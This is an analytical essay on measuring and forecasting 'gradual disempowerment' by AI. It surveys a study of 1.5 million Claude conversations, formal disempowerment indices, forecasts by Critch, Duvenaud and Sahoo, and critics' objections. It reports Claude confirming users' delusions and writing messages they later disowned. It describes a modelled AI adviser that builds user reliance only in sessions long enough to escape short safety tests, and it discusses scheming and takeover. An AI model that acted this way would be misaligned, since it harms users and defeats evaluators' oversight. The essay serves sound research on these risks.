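Unemployment shows no sign of mass displacement. Fortune reported a US rate of 4.4% for December 2025, and HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reported 4.0% for November 2026. But hiring has been weak. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from about 2 million in 2024.

Low unemployment is evidence against a sudden collapse in demand for workers, but only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. If everyone lived comfortably on dividends or a basic income and stopped looking, unemployment could be close to zero even though nobody needed human labour. The share of adults in work would be a better indicator, though ageing and longer education also lower it.

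Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Proponents and sceptics would both expect these numbers to rise. The survey also covers only people with jobs, so if a firm replaced its whole accounts department with AI, those employees would drop out of the survey rather than count as daily users.

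### Douglas's research list and a dashboard

In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's two lead authors, published a list of projects he hoped others would take on. He wanted studies of historical parallels such as the printing press, and analyses of whether property rights and other legal foundations would survive in a world with powerful AI. He also suggested simulating large groups of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them.

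One project was to work out how to measure gradual disempowerment. Douglas asked which features of the world were relevant and how to measure and forecast them. He wanted a representative portfolio of indicators that made some allowance for things that matter but are hard to measure. The indicators would also have to make sense to different audiences, including governments, which he noted might have reasons to reduce human influence.

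Douglas called this "the project I most wish I could personally do", but said he was "making no effort to actually do it". He did not think it was hopelessly difficult, and he expected even small parts of it to be useful. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make progress on many of the projects in his list in 10 to 20 hours. He offered comments to the first ten people who sent him a one-page plan or draft on any of the topics, and later reported receiving seven.

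A set of indicators chosen in advance would be much better evidence than one chosen afterwards. Suppose there are ten independent indicators, each equally likely to move in the worrying or the reassuring direction in a given year. The chance that all ten move in any one direction is 1 in 1,024. Even if nothing was happening, proponents and sceptics could therefore each find an indicator that supported their view almost every year. Only fixing the weight of each indicator in advance would prevent this.

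Douglas also worried about how to act on indicators without making them unreliable. When people are rewarded for improving a measure, it tends to stop measuring what it used to, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a government set a target for human-made news, for instance, publishers could put a journalist's name on AI-written articles.

The volunteer website *Tracking AI Influence* is a small step in this direction. It shows three key indicators next to a feed of news about AI in government, business and society, and links to the 2025 paper's website for background. It is not presented as a response to Douglas, and its three indicators fall short of the portfolio he had in mind. The introduction explains why AI's growing influence might be a problem but gives no level at which any indicator should cause alarm.

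The site's stated subject is the influence of AI, but the thesis is about the influence of people, and AI's influence can rise without people's falling. For example, if a town council uses AI to summarize ten thousand comments from residents that nobody would otherwise have read, both the AI and the residents gain influence over the council's decision.

### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

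The most detailed measurement so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had both helped write the 2025 paper.

Sharma and colleagues count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. Because it is rarely clear from a transcript what someone truly values, they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's potential to disempower a patient, which exists because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether the patient is actually disempowered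 depends on what the doctor does.

An AI model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each of three kinds of harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written.

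| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Severe cases | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms delusions or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

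The severe rate for distorted beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. In some of the cases they found, Claude told users they were right about elaborate plots against them, or confirmed that they were prophets or divine beings. In others, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

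The model also rated four circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Among severe cases, vulnerability was the most common, appearing in about 1 in 300 conversations. The rates of disempowerment potential mostly rose with the severity of each circumstance. The attachment ratings come closest to the indicator of human-AI relationships that Kulveit and colleagues proposed, though the ratings cover only one company's users.

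Rates also varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for society and culture and about 5% for health. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

These rates are rough, despite their decimal places. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, so it could often have rated a moderate case as severe. Severe ratings are so rare that if the model wrongly gave one to just 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Other errors make the rates too low. The screening step missed just over 10% of relevant conversations, and users who regretted following advice might never have returned to say so. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating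 the rates as precise estimates, and regard their figures for actual harm as probable lower bounds.

### The trend to November 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using conversations in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They used about 564,000 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, with nearly 43,000 from each month except November 2025, which had about 6,500.

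Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. By November 2025, moderate vulnerability appeared in about 4% of rated conversations. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs reached about 1% in August 2025, then fell partway back.

The rates rose partly because people rated more conversations about personal matters and fewer about software. This shift can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, and new models alone should have caused a more abrupt change. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any one cause.

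Relying on rated conversations is a serious limitation because people choose which conversations to rate, and their reasons can change. Suppose that, of every 100 ratings, 5 concern conversations with disempowerment potential and 20 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the mistakes, 10 of those complaints disappear, and the measured rate rises from 5% to 5.6% (5 of 90) although nobody has become more dependent. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and their data fit it to some extent, since the proportion of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. However, a large increase in the measured rate would require a larger shift of this kind.

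Conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down also can't be combined with the December sample to extend the trend, because the two groups differ too much. A second week of ordinary conversations, classified in the same way, would be far more informative than another year of user-rated ones. Other companies could classify their own ordinary conversations too, because the classification instructions are public.

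Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This held even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted on advice against their own values, which they often regretted. Approval is therefore a poor sign that someone has not been misled, and surveys of public contentment could miss a loss of influence for the same reason.

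Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, a second AI system that scores responses by how much people tend to like them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit these answers from Claude, generated 32 responses to each, and used a preference model to select among them. Selecting the highest-scoring responses did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. This suggests that ordinary training does not strongly push chatbots towards disempowering people or do much to prevent it.

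### From individuals to institutions

Individual reliance on chatbots is weak evidence about whether institutions still answer to people. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured, and write that it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A government could stop needing its citizens' taxes even if no citizen ever asked a chatbot for advice. It is also possible for millions of people to have chatbots write their romantic messages and still vote their government out of office.

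The classification also leaves out most of the delegation relevant to the 2025 paper. Its rules treat technical work as harmless, so a programmer who lets AI write all of her code scores zero. A student who has AI write a whole science essay also scores zero, while one who does the same for an ethics essay scores "mild", because ethics involves value judgements. These rules make sense for studying whether individuals act on their own values, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about firms and states no longer needing human work, and a company that hands all its programming to AI is a clear example. The low rate in software development is thus partly a product of the definition, and is not a reason to worry less about the economy.

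Sharma and colleagues suggest one way individual reliance on AI could affect institutions. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams outperform people working unaided, but their work does not reflect the values of their human members, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. One could test this by giving the same value-laden task, such as drafting a housing policy, to people with and without AI, and asking each group some weeks later whether the result expressed what they wanted. The study of Claude conversations did not examine teams or follow people over time, so it can't show whether this is happening.

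### Formal indices

Two theoretical works from 2026 define disempowerment mathematically, but neither measures it in any real society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). It says that the scale is not calibrated and has no universal threshold. It also leaves open how to account for unevenly distributed influence, so a dictatorship and a democracy could receive the same score unless someone specified whose influence counts.

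Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, goes further by defining an index, but only for one person and one AI adviser. The index is the value the person could have secured alone minus the value they can expect after dealing with the adviser, both judged by what they wanted at the start. If someone could have secured 100 units alone and can expect 80 after dealing with the adviser, the index is 20.

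The model also tracks reliance, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, reliance fades by a fraction *d* of its current level, and the adviser's messages can add a fraction *g* of whatever independence remains:

new reliance = (1 − *d*) × old reliance + *g* × (1 − old reliance)

If *g* and *d* stay constant, reliance settles at *g* ÷ (*g* + *d*). If *g* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.05, the person ends up following the advice two-thirds of the time, however much they relied on it at first.

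Suppose the adviser earns a reward whenever the person approves of its answer. Building reliance then increases its total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A safety test that used only short conversations could therefore miss the behaviour. This is a good reason to follow the same users for months, which the study of Claude conversations could not do because it examined each conversation separately.

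## Dates and probabilities given or withheld

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) gave no probability for gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave Wiblin one for a broader kind of disaster in an interview recorded in August 2025. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) published the most detailed forecast, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. Sahoo (2026) used a mathematical model in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* to estimate how many years disempowerment would take to become irreversible. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong also gave a rough figure.

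Averaging these figures would make no sense, because they cover different events.

| Who | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | People gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result | 50% | Control mostly ceded 2030–2040, last deaths 2040–2050 |
| Duvenaud, August 2025 | The world loses almost everything Duvenaud values | 70–80% | By 2100 |
| Duvenaud, same interview | The same, if a flourishing world of competing AI systems counts as good | 5–10% | No separate date |
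| LessWrong commenter | Gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and loss of democracy | About 40% | None |
| Sahoo, March 2026 | Institutions irreversibly lose the human ability to challenge AI decisions | None | 15–20 years after AGI starts allocating resources, or 25–35 with standard safeguards |

### Critch's forecast

Critch puts humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. The remaining 85% consists of a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first AGI systems and a 50% chance of extinction from gradually handing control to AGI later. Critch assigns 80% of each risk to a specific period. This gives a 28% chance that an early loss of control makes extinction unavoidable before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040, and a 40% chance that the gradual handover takes place between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and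 2050.

Critch's "additional" 50% could be read as half of whatever remains after the first risk, but Critch confirmed in replies under the LessWrong copy of the post that the two events don't overlap and that their probabilities add up. Critch's chance of gradual extinction if humanity avoids the early loss of control is therefore 50 ÷ 65, or about 77%. Kulveit and colleagues quote the 50% on its own, which makes the claim seem much less bold than it is.

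The dated portions add up to 68%, which leaves 17 points undated in the post, but in the replies Critch puts the whole 85% before 2050. This forecast can be scored only if people survive. If they are still around in 2051, its Brier score will be 0.85², or about 0.72, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to every question.

Critch asks readers to treat the 85% as a "conditional forecast" that they should change if they can. The forecast already allows for their efforts, because in the replies Critch describes the 15% as humanity's chance of succeeding in keeping enough power over the economy. A judge can therefore score the forecast as it stands, and survival would count against it even if Critch credited that survival to people who took the warning seriously.

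Critch's event is narrower than gradual disempowerment because it ends in extinction. Outcomes in which people hand over control and survive fall within the remaining 15%, so Critch's probability of any gradual handover must lie between 50% and 65%. In the 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues think that people and institutions following their ordinary incentives is enough to cause disempowerment. Critch also relies on "successionism", the acceptance that machines will replace humanity, and expects 1–10% of people to hold this attitude. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks more than 1% of AI developers already do, and perhaps as many as 10%. A properly sampled survey could check that estimate now.

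### What Critch's forecast implies for 2035

Even if Critch is right about the gradual route, we would see very little of the final outcome by 2035. If we spread the 40% evenly over the decade, the decisive handover has a 20% chance of happening by the start of 2035, and the deaths would come later. Critch agrees that if everyone were dead by 2035, the most likely cause would be a loss of control. Critch puts that risk at 35% in total, which gives people at least a 65% chance of being alive in 2035. If they are alive then, the odds that Critch is right should fall by about a third at most.

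Critch gives an 80% chance of AGI before the end of 2029, and wrote in 2024 that the later problems might not become obvious "for another 5-10 years", or until roughly 2029 to 2034. By then, Critch expects a "machine economy" to be flourishing, made up of the industries needed to build and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. A "human economy" of health care, farming, education, entertainment and environmental care would languish. Critch says the health-care industry might disappear in the 2030s.

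National accounts already record output by industry, but Critch's division is too rough for a test. Construction firms build flats as well as data centres, so a housing boom would count as growth in the machine economy. Health care could also shrink as a share of spending because AI had made it cheap, so it would be better to count treatments than dollars. If people in 2035 are getting as much food and medical care as ever, and mines and freight companies still need most of their workers, an enormous amount would have to change in the five years left in Critch's main window for the handover.

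The AGI forecast can be scored sooner, by the end of 2029. If AGI has clearly not arrived by then, Critch's 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, and the later dates lose most of their basis. A judge would first need an agreed test for AGI, because without one, both sides could claim to have been right.

### Duvenaud's forecast

Duvenaud told Wiblin that the chance of "doom" by 2100 was something like 70% to 80%. Duvenaud uses the word to mean a world that has lost almost everything he values and shows no prospect of producing anything else worthwhile. People need not be dead in such a world, but might, for example, exist only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

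Wiblin asked how much of the risk was gradual and how much was sudden, but Duvenaud gave a single probability of doom, 70–80%, that covered both. That figure is therefore only an upper limit on Duvenaud's probability of doom through gradual disempowerment. Attributing all of it to the 2025 paper overstates what Duvenaud committed to.

The figure also depends heavily on what counts as bad. Wiblin asked how it would change if a dynamic future full of intelligent beings counted as good, even if we would not find their activities beautiful. Duvenaud answered 5% to 10%, mainly for the chance that one stable power takes over and gets its values wrong. So at least 60 of Duvenaud's 70 to 80 percentage points depend on a moral judgement, and two people who agreed on every fact about the world in 2100 could still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

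Duvenaud expects life to get better before it gets worse. Almost every good and service would become cheaper, and people might enjoy their "luxury apartments" for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. The frightening phase would begin once the economy had doubled so many times that something basic, such as land or power, ran short. Duvenaud adds that people might lose the competition for political power before then.

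Duvenaud gives no date for the shortage, but growth rates limit how soon it could come. He imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. Growing a thousandfold would take about 350 years at 2% a year and about 26 years at 30%. To get there by 2100, the economy would have to grow by almost 10% a year. Growth can be measured without any judgement about values, and if it stayed near 2% for several decades, the economic part of Duvenaud's story would become much less likely this century.

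Critch and Duvenaud disagree about the 2040s. If people are alive and comfortable in 2051, Critch's forecast will have failed badly, but Duvenaud could say that this was the pleasant phase. Critics should therefore score the two forecasts separately. Otherwise supporters could point to Critch's forecast if things go wrong early and to Duvenaud's if they don't.

### When a takeover interrupts the process

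Duvenaud told Wiblin that the most likely future is one in which gradual disempowerment progresses partway before being interrupted, either because people fail to make AI systems do what they want or because a much faster takeover occurs. People might then be unable to tell whether the slower process would have continued to completion.

Suppose a proponent and a sceptic both think there is a 50% chance of an interruption before 2100. If there isn't one, the proponent gives gradual disempowerment a 70% chance and the sceptic gives it 10%. Their overall forecasts are:

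| Outcome by 2100 | Proponent | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| A takeover interrupts the process | 50% | 50% |
| Gradual disempowerment runs its course | 35% | 5% |
| People keep control | 15% | 45% |

Suppose the takeover happens. The proponent and the sceptic both gave it a 50% chance, so it should not change the odds between their views. They disagreed about what would happen without a takeover, which can no longer be observed. Yet the question "Will gradual disempowerment run its course by 2100?" resolves as "no", which gives the proponent a Brier score of 0.35², or about 0.12, and the sceptic a much better score of 0.05², or about 0.003.

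A conditional question becomes void if a takeover comes first, so the sceptic gets no undeserved credit. But we also learn nothing from a void question, and the question may well be void if Duvenaud is right about the most likely future.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an interruption. Critch counts an extinction as loss of control even if automated industries finally crowd people out, because by then people can't prevent it. This rule is clear but could be unfair to the gradual disempowerment thesis. A government that had let AI run its army for ten years might fall to a takeover that would have failed against human soldiers. Under Critch's rule, the thesis would get no credit for the weakness it described. Forecasts about intermediate steps, such as how much of the army AI would run by a given year, could still be scored.

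### Figures and phrases that cover too much

A LessWrong commenter gave a single estimate of "40%-ish" for gradual disempowerment and extreme power concentration with a loss of democracy. The commenter considered a direct AI takeover much less likely, at about 10% after precautions, and put the chance of AI systems scheming against people at 20%.

The 40% has no date, and it combines power concentration with gradual disempowerment, so little can be inferred from it about disempowerment alone. The split could be 35 points for power concentration and 5 for disempowerment, or the reverse. Someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is very unlikely could therefore accept the 40%. If a dictator used AI to abolish elections, the commenter would have been right, but the gradual disempowerment thesis might still be wrong, because at least one person would have kept a great deal of influence.

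Other writers use words where a number would help. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline scenario and says it is "unlikely that humans survive it for long". It gives no probability for "unlikely" and no length of time for "for long". The baseline also applies only if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, so someone could call gradual disempowerment the default and still expect something else to happen, as Duvenaud does.

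Sceptics also leave out probabilities. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people could lose power without any AI explicitly seeking it, but rates such paths "a lot less worrying" than those with power-seeking AI. Someone who gave the paths without power-seeking AI a 30% chance and those with it 60% could agree, and so could someone who gave them 0.1% and 1%, though only the former would have much reason to worry about gradual disempowerment.

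### Sahoo's model

Sahoo argues that the main cause of gradual disempowerment will be "policy myopia", the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and more serious problems. Once AGI systems help to allocate public resources, institutions will start to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and cut it back. Officials will then lose the skill and standing they need to challenge the systems. Sahoo predicts that disempowerment will become irreversible within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions.

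The count starts when AGI systems begin to allocate resources, so these are not calendar dates, and Sahoo attaches no probability to them. They come from an equation for how the human capacity to contest and change AI recommendations shrinks each year:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 × *U*)

*D* is the share of decisions that institutions make without human deliberation, from 0 to 1. *U* is 1 in a year when people's capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. If AI makes every decision, capacity falls by 17% a year when officials get no practice and by 8% when they somehow stay in practice.

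The loss becomes irreversible when capacity drops below a threshold, but Sahoo gives no value for the threshold in the text. It matters a great deal. Applying the equation with AI making every decision from the start gives these results:

| Threshold, as a share of original capacity | Years to reach it at 8% a year | Years to reach it at 17% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 25% | 17 | 7 |
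| 10% | 28 | 12 |
| 5% | 36 | 16 |

Sahoo's estimate of 15 to 20 years fits both a threshold of 25% with the slower loss and a threshold of 5% with the faster one. A threshold of 50% would make the process irreversible in less than a decade. Testing the estimate requires knowing which threshold Sahoo used and how to measure it in a real ministry.

Sahoo also tries losses of 3% from delegation and 2% from disuse, which give 40 to 50 years, and losses of 15% from each, which give 8 to 12. Because capacity falls below the threshold every time, Sahoo concludes that the endpoint is robust and only the timing is uncertain. But nothing in the equation can raise capacity, so if institutions keep delegating a substantial share of decisions, capacity must eventually fall below any threshold, whatever the rates. Sahoo has assumed the endpoint, so the simulations can't provide independent evidence for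 it.

Adding recovery to the equation changes the result. Suppose training restores 10% of the missing capacity each year. Even with the full 17% annual loss, capacity then settles at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.17), or about 37% of its original level, and never falls to a threshold of 25%. Oberman's model of a person and an AI adviser allows for this kind of recovery. Sahoo argues that institutions won't pay for recovery because the money would do more elsewhere. That may be true, but it is the point a sceptic would dispute.

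The evidence for the 8% and 9% rates is weak. For the 9%, Sahoo cites research as showing that people lose 10–20% of a complex mental skill per month without practice, and scales this to about 8–12% a year. Losing 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year. Two paragraphs later, Sahoo gives a similar conversion, 60–95% a year, and then describes 9% as conservative. Sahoo makes the same mistake in arguing for the 8% rate, treating a monthly decline of 10–15% in people's ability to correct AI as roughly annual.

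Some of the cited studies also look like poor matches, judging by their titles. The source for the 10–20% monthly loss is "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". For the capability that organizations lose when people change roles, Sahoo cites "Feeding the beast", which Kulveit and colleagues describe as an argument about corporate capitalism. Sahoo's figures for privatized prisons and military contracting, about 8% and 10–12% a year, are more relevant, but they concern governments handing work to other people, who might be easier or harder to challenge than an AI system.

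Sahoo checks the model against the US federal budget, where spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 after inflation. That 39% fall works out to about 2.8% a year, far slower than the 8% or 17% in the main scenario. The budget figures also measure money, whereas the model is about people's ability to contest decisions, and most of those years came before governments could have delegated much to AI.

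The estimates for the standard safeguards are also inconsistent. In the main text, Sahoo says these safeguards delay irreversibility to 25–35 years. A chart gives 25 years, plus or minus 4. In the sensitivity analysis, the safeguards add 5 to 10 years, which would put irreversibility at 20–30 years.

Sahoo's list of warning signs is more useful than the dates. It includes how long prevention experts stay in their jobs compared with crisis agency staff, and how often people challenge AI recommendations. Researchers could start recording both now without guessing an erosion rate, though the second measure would be as ambiguous as any count of rejected advice.

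### The case for withholding dates

Kulveit and colleagues have good reasons not to name a year. Their argument is about what happens once AI can replace people, and it doesn't depend on when that will be. A dated forecast would combine a claim about what will happen with a claim about when.

Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance of gradual disempowerment within 20 years of AI becoming able to do nearly all paid work. One puts the chance of such AI by 2030 at 80%, and the other puts it at 20%. If we count only the cases where AI reaches that level by 2030, the first person's forecast of disempowerment by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and the second's is 12%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of four even though they agree about the thesis. If people are still in control in 2050, the first person may have been wrong only about the speed of AI progress.

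Dates can also mislead governments about when to act. Kulveit and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that a slow disaster can matter for policy today because near-term choices may determine whether it becomes inevitable. A government that heard "2090" might wait, even if its last good chance to act was in the 2030s. This is an argument for forecasting instead the year after which it would be too late to prevent the disaster, which would be harder to check but more useful to a government.

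Muehlhauser found little track record to support forecasts several decades ahead. Duvenaud described to Wiblin one attempt to improve on this, in which researchers train a language model only on text from before, say, 1930, then check how much probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940. If a forecasting method works well on the past, they can apply it to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask about 2035. This might eventually give proponents a better basis for dates than personal judgement, although a method that worked for 1940 might fail in a world where AI does most of the work.

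Uncertainty about timing and disagreement among co-authors are much weaker reasons for withholding probabilities than for withholding dates. Someone who has no idea when AI will be able to do nearly all paid work can still say how likely disempowerment would be within 20 years of that point. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) has six authors, who may disagree about the probability, but each could publish an estimate.

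The case for withholding dates also gets weaker as AI improves. Anyone who agrees with Critch that AGI will probably arrive before 2030 can't cite uncertainty about its arrival as a reason to make no predictions about the 2040s. How quickly institutions would stop needing people and whether voters and governments could reverse that change remain uncertain, but the thesis is supposed to answer those questions.

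## Questions on which proponents and critics disagree

The critics who have argued most closely with Kulveit and colleagues mostly accept that AI could do nearly all paid work, but disagree with them about what would happen next. Four questions recur: whether reliable AI systems would remove the danger, whether owning capital would keep people influential, which safeguard would fail first, and whether society would push back. Each is a potential *crux*, a question whose answer would move one or both sides towards agreement.

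### Does the danger survive if AI systems reliably serve their users?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that gradual disempowerment would occur if each AI system did what the person or organization in charge of it intended (single-single alignment) and if achieving this added little to the system's cost. He still worries that some people would use such systems to seize power from others, but that would be power concentration rather than gradual disempowerment.

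He starts from the fact that people now hold the wealth and formal authority. If AI is cheap, each person can have a capable AI representative to look after their interests. Whenever a rival finds a good way to gain power, the representative can use the same method for its owner. Owners who save rather than spend should therefore keep roughly their initial share of influence, without having to agree on anything with each other. They can also ask their AI for advice. For example, a shareholder whose AI warned that a new way of running the company would leave shareholders powerless would vote against it.

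Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is a ratio, so it doesn't commit him to a particular probability.

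Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees the danger goes away. If it means only that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks the danger remains. Davidson considered this weaker definition and still disagreed, so their disagreement is about more than the definition.

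Proponents and critics also disagree about whom a government's AI systems would serve. Kulveit expects them to serve the government as an institution, leaving politicians nominally in charge and approving decisions they had no real part in. If the systems instead served one person, such as the president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

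A good test would be a case where the head of an institution wants something that the institution's routines and incentives work against. Suppose a minister tells a department's AI systems to plan for halving the department. If ministers get what they ask for at least as often as they did from human civil servants, Davidson looks right. If the systems obey routine orders but weaken or delay orders like this one, Kulveit looks right. Researchers could start comparing such cases as soon as a few departments rely heavily on AI, which should be long before disempowerment is irreversible. They would have to check that the systems were working as their developers intended, since otherwise a failure to comply might only show that the AI was misaligned.

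One of Kulveit's co-authors tentatively suggested that even perfectly faithful AI representatives might not solve problems that require many parties to cooperate. The co-author thinks the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as all the parties get smarter together. In an arms race, AI diplomats might find a settlement that human diplomats had missed. But they might also compete to commit to threats in advance, or the weaker side might reject a complicated deal for fear of losing power later.

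Researchers could test this now by having AI negotiators of different abilities bargain over the same simulated arms race and checking whether the more capable ones reach agreement more often. The results would be only modest evidence, because a simulation has no real stakes, but they would be available early.

#### A one-time cost or a permanent one

A proponent of the thesis offered a simple model with two competing teams of people and AI. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives, so the first team wins and its people lose control.

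Greenblatt replied that an aligned AI could pursue power just as hard while its people kept the final say over how to use it, so the condition would put them at almost no disadvantage. He accepted that the disadvantage would be larger if alignment remained unsolved. In his example, the second team is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind the first to three months ahead, and it spends a month on safety work that has a 50% chance of success. It stays in front only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. Its chance of winning with its people in control is therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, compared with 1/2 if safety work took no time and always succeeded.

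Greenblatt thinks accepting a one-time loss of this kind would be enough, and believes his opponents expect a permanent one. The difference matters a great deal in the long run. The table shows the careful group's share of resources if it and a careless rival start with equal resources and the rival grows by 10% a year. The growth rates and the size of the loss are arbitrary.

| Years later | Careful group loses 10% once, then grows equally fast | Careful group grows by 8% a year |
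|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 50% |
| 50 | 47% | 29% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% |
| 200 | 47% | 2% |

One could follow firms that keep people in charge to see whether they fall behind once or fall further behind every year. A two-percentage-point difference in growth would be hard to detect within a few years because firms' growth varies so much for other reasons, but it would leave several decades to respond. A twenty-point difference would be easier to detect but would leave much less time.

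Davidson gives a reason to expect the extra cost of making AI reliable to be temporary. If AI systems are reasonably well aligned, companies can set millions of them to work on alignment, thinking a hundred times faster than people, while society is still changing. The systems would either improve each other until alignment was no longer a problem or be so misaligned that they sabotaged the work, in which case the threat would be an ordinary AI takeover. He admits that they could also get stuck in between, neither seeking power nor caring much about helping, and he finds gradual disempowerment most plausible in that case. A steady fall in the extra cost as the systems improved would support his view, and companies could report that cost now.

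Davidson and Kulveit could both be right that ordinary citizens will lose their influence, and disagree only about whether a few dozen leaders and owners will keep theirs. We could only settle this by seeing whether those few could still get what they wanted after everyone else had lost power, and that evidence would come too late to help most people.

### Will owning capital keep people influential?

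Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he doesn't think this would make them powerless. By default, people will own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to those owners. If they do earn wages, competition should push the wages down to the cost of running them, because anyone can quickly build more computers and run more copies. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give people the money. He expects wealth to become much more concentrated but still belong to people.

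He also sees no reason for competition to favour AI systems that own property. An investor can let an AI make as much money as possible, without any supervision, and still own the proceeds.

Proponents sometimes illustrate competitive pressure with two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and runs five AI workers for the other $5,000, while its rival runs ten AI workers. If each worker produces the same amount, the rival produces ten units for every six the first company produces, and it attracts the investors. The example explains why people would lose their jobs but not their wealth, since the investors may themselves be people.

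Kulveit replies that that ownership might not be secure. Investors could struggle to hold a representative share of the economy while AI was transforming it, because the most valuable companies might be new ones they didn't own. Property rights and any tax on AI also depend on a state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more heavily than before.

Davidson objected that people's property already depends entirely on the state. A co-author replied on Kulveit's behalf that wages limit the damage if the state fails to protect that property. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good answer because it explains how the same theft could be a setback today but permanent ruin in an economy that didn't need human work.

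The co-author's other argument is weaker. At the time of the exchange, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even if an AI adviser told them to. Another participant pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The co-author replied that AI systems inside the most successful companies could copy themselves and build on their advantage. But people inside those companies would have AI systems too. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, as he already expected.

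Owners don't need to understand their companies to profit from them. One co-author admitted to having very little sense of what the companies in their own portfolio were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in the companies they run. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger replied that shareholders get most of the profits anyway. Today's stock market is evidence for Roger's point, although the people who run today's companies need wages, investors and customers.

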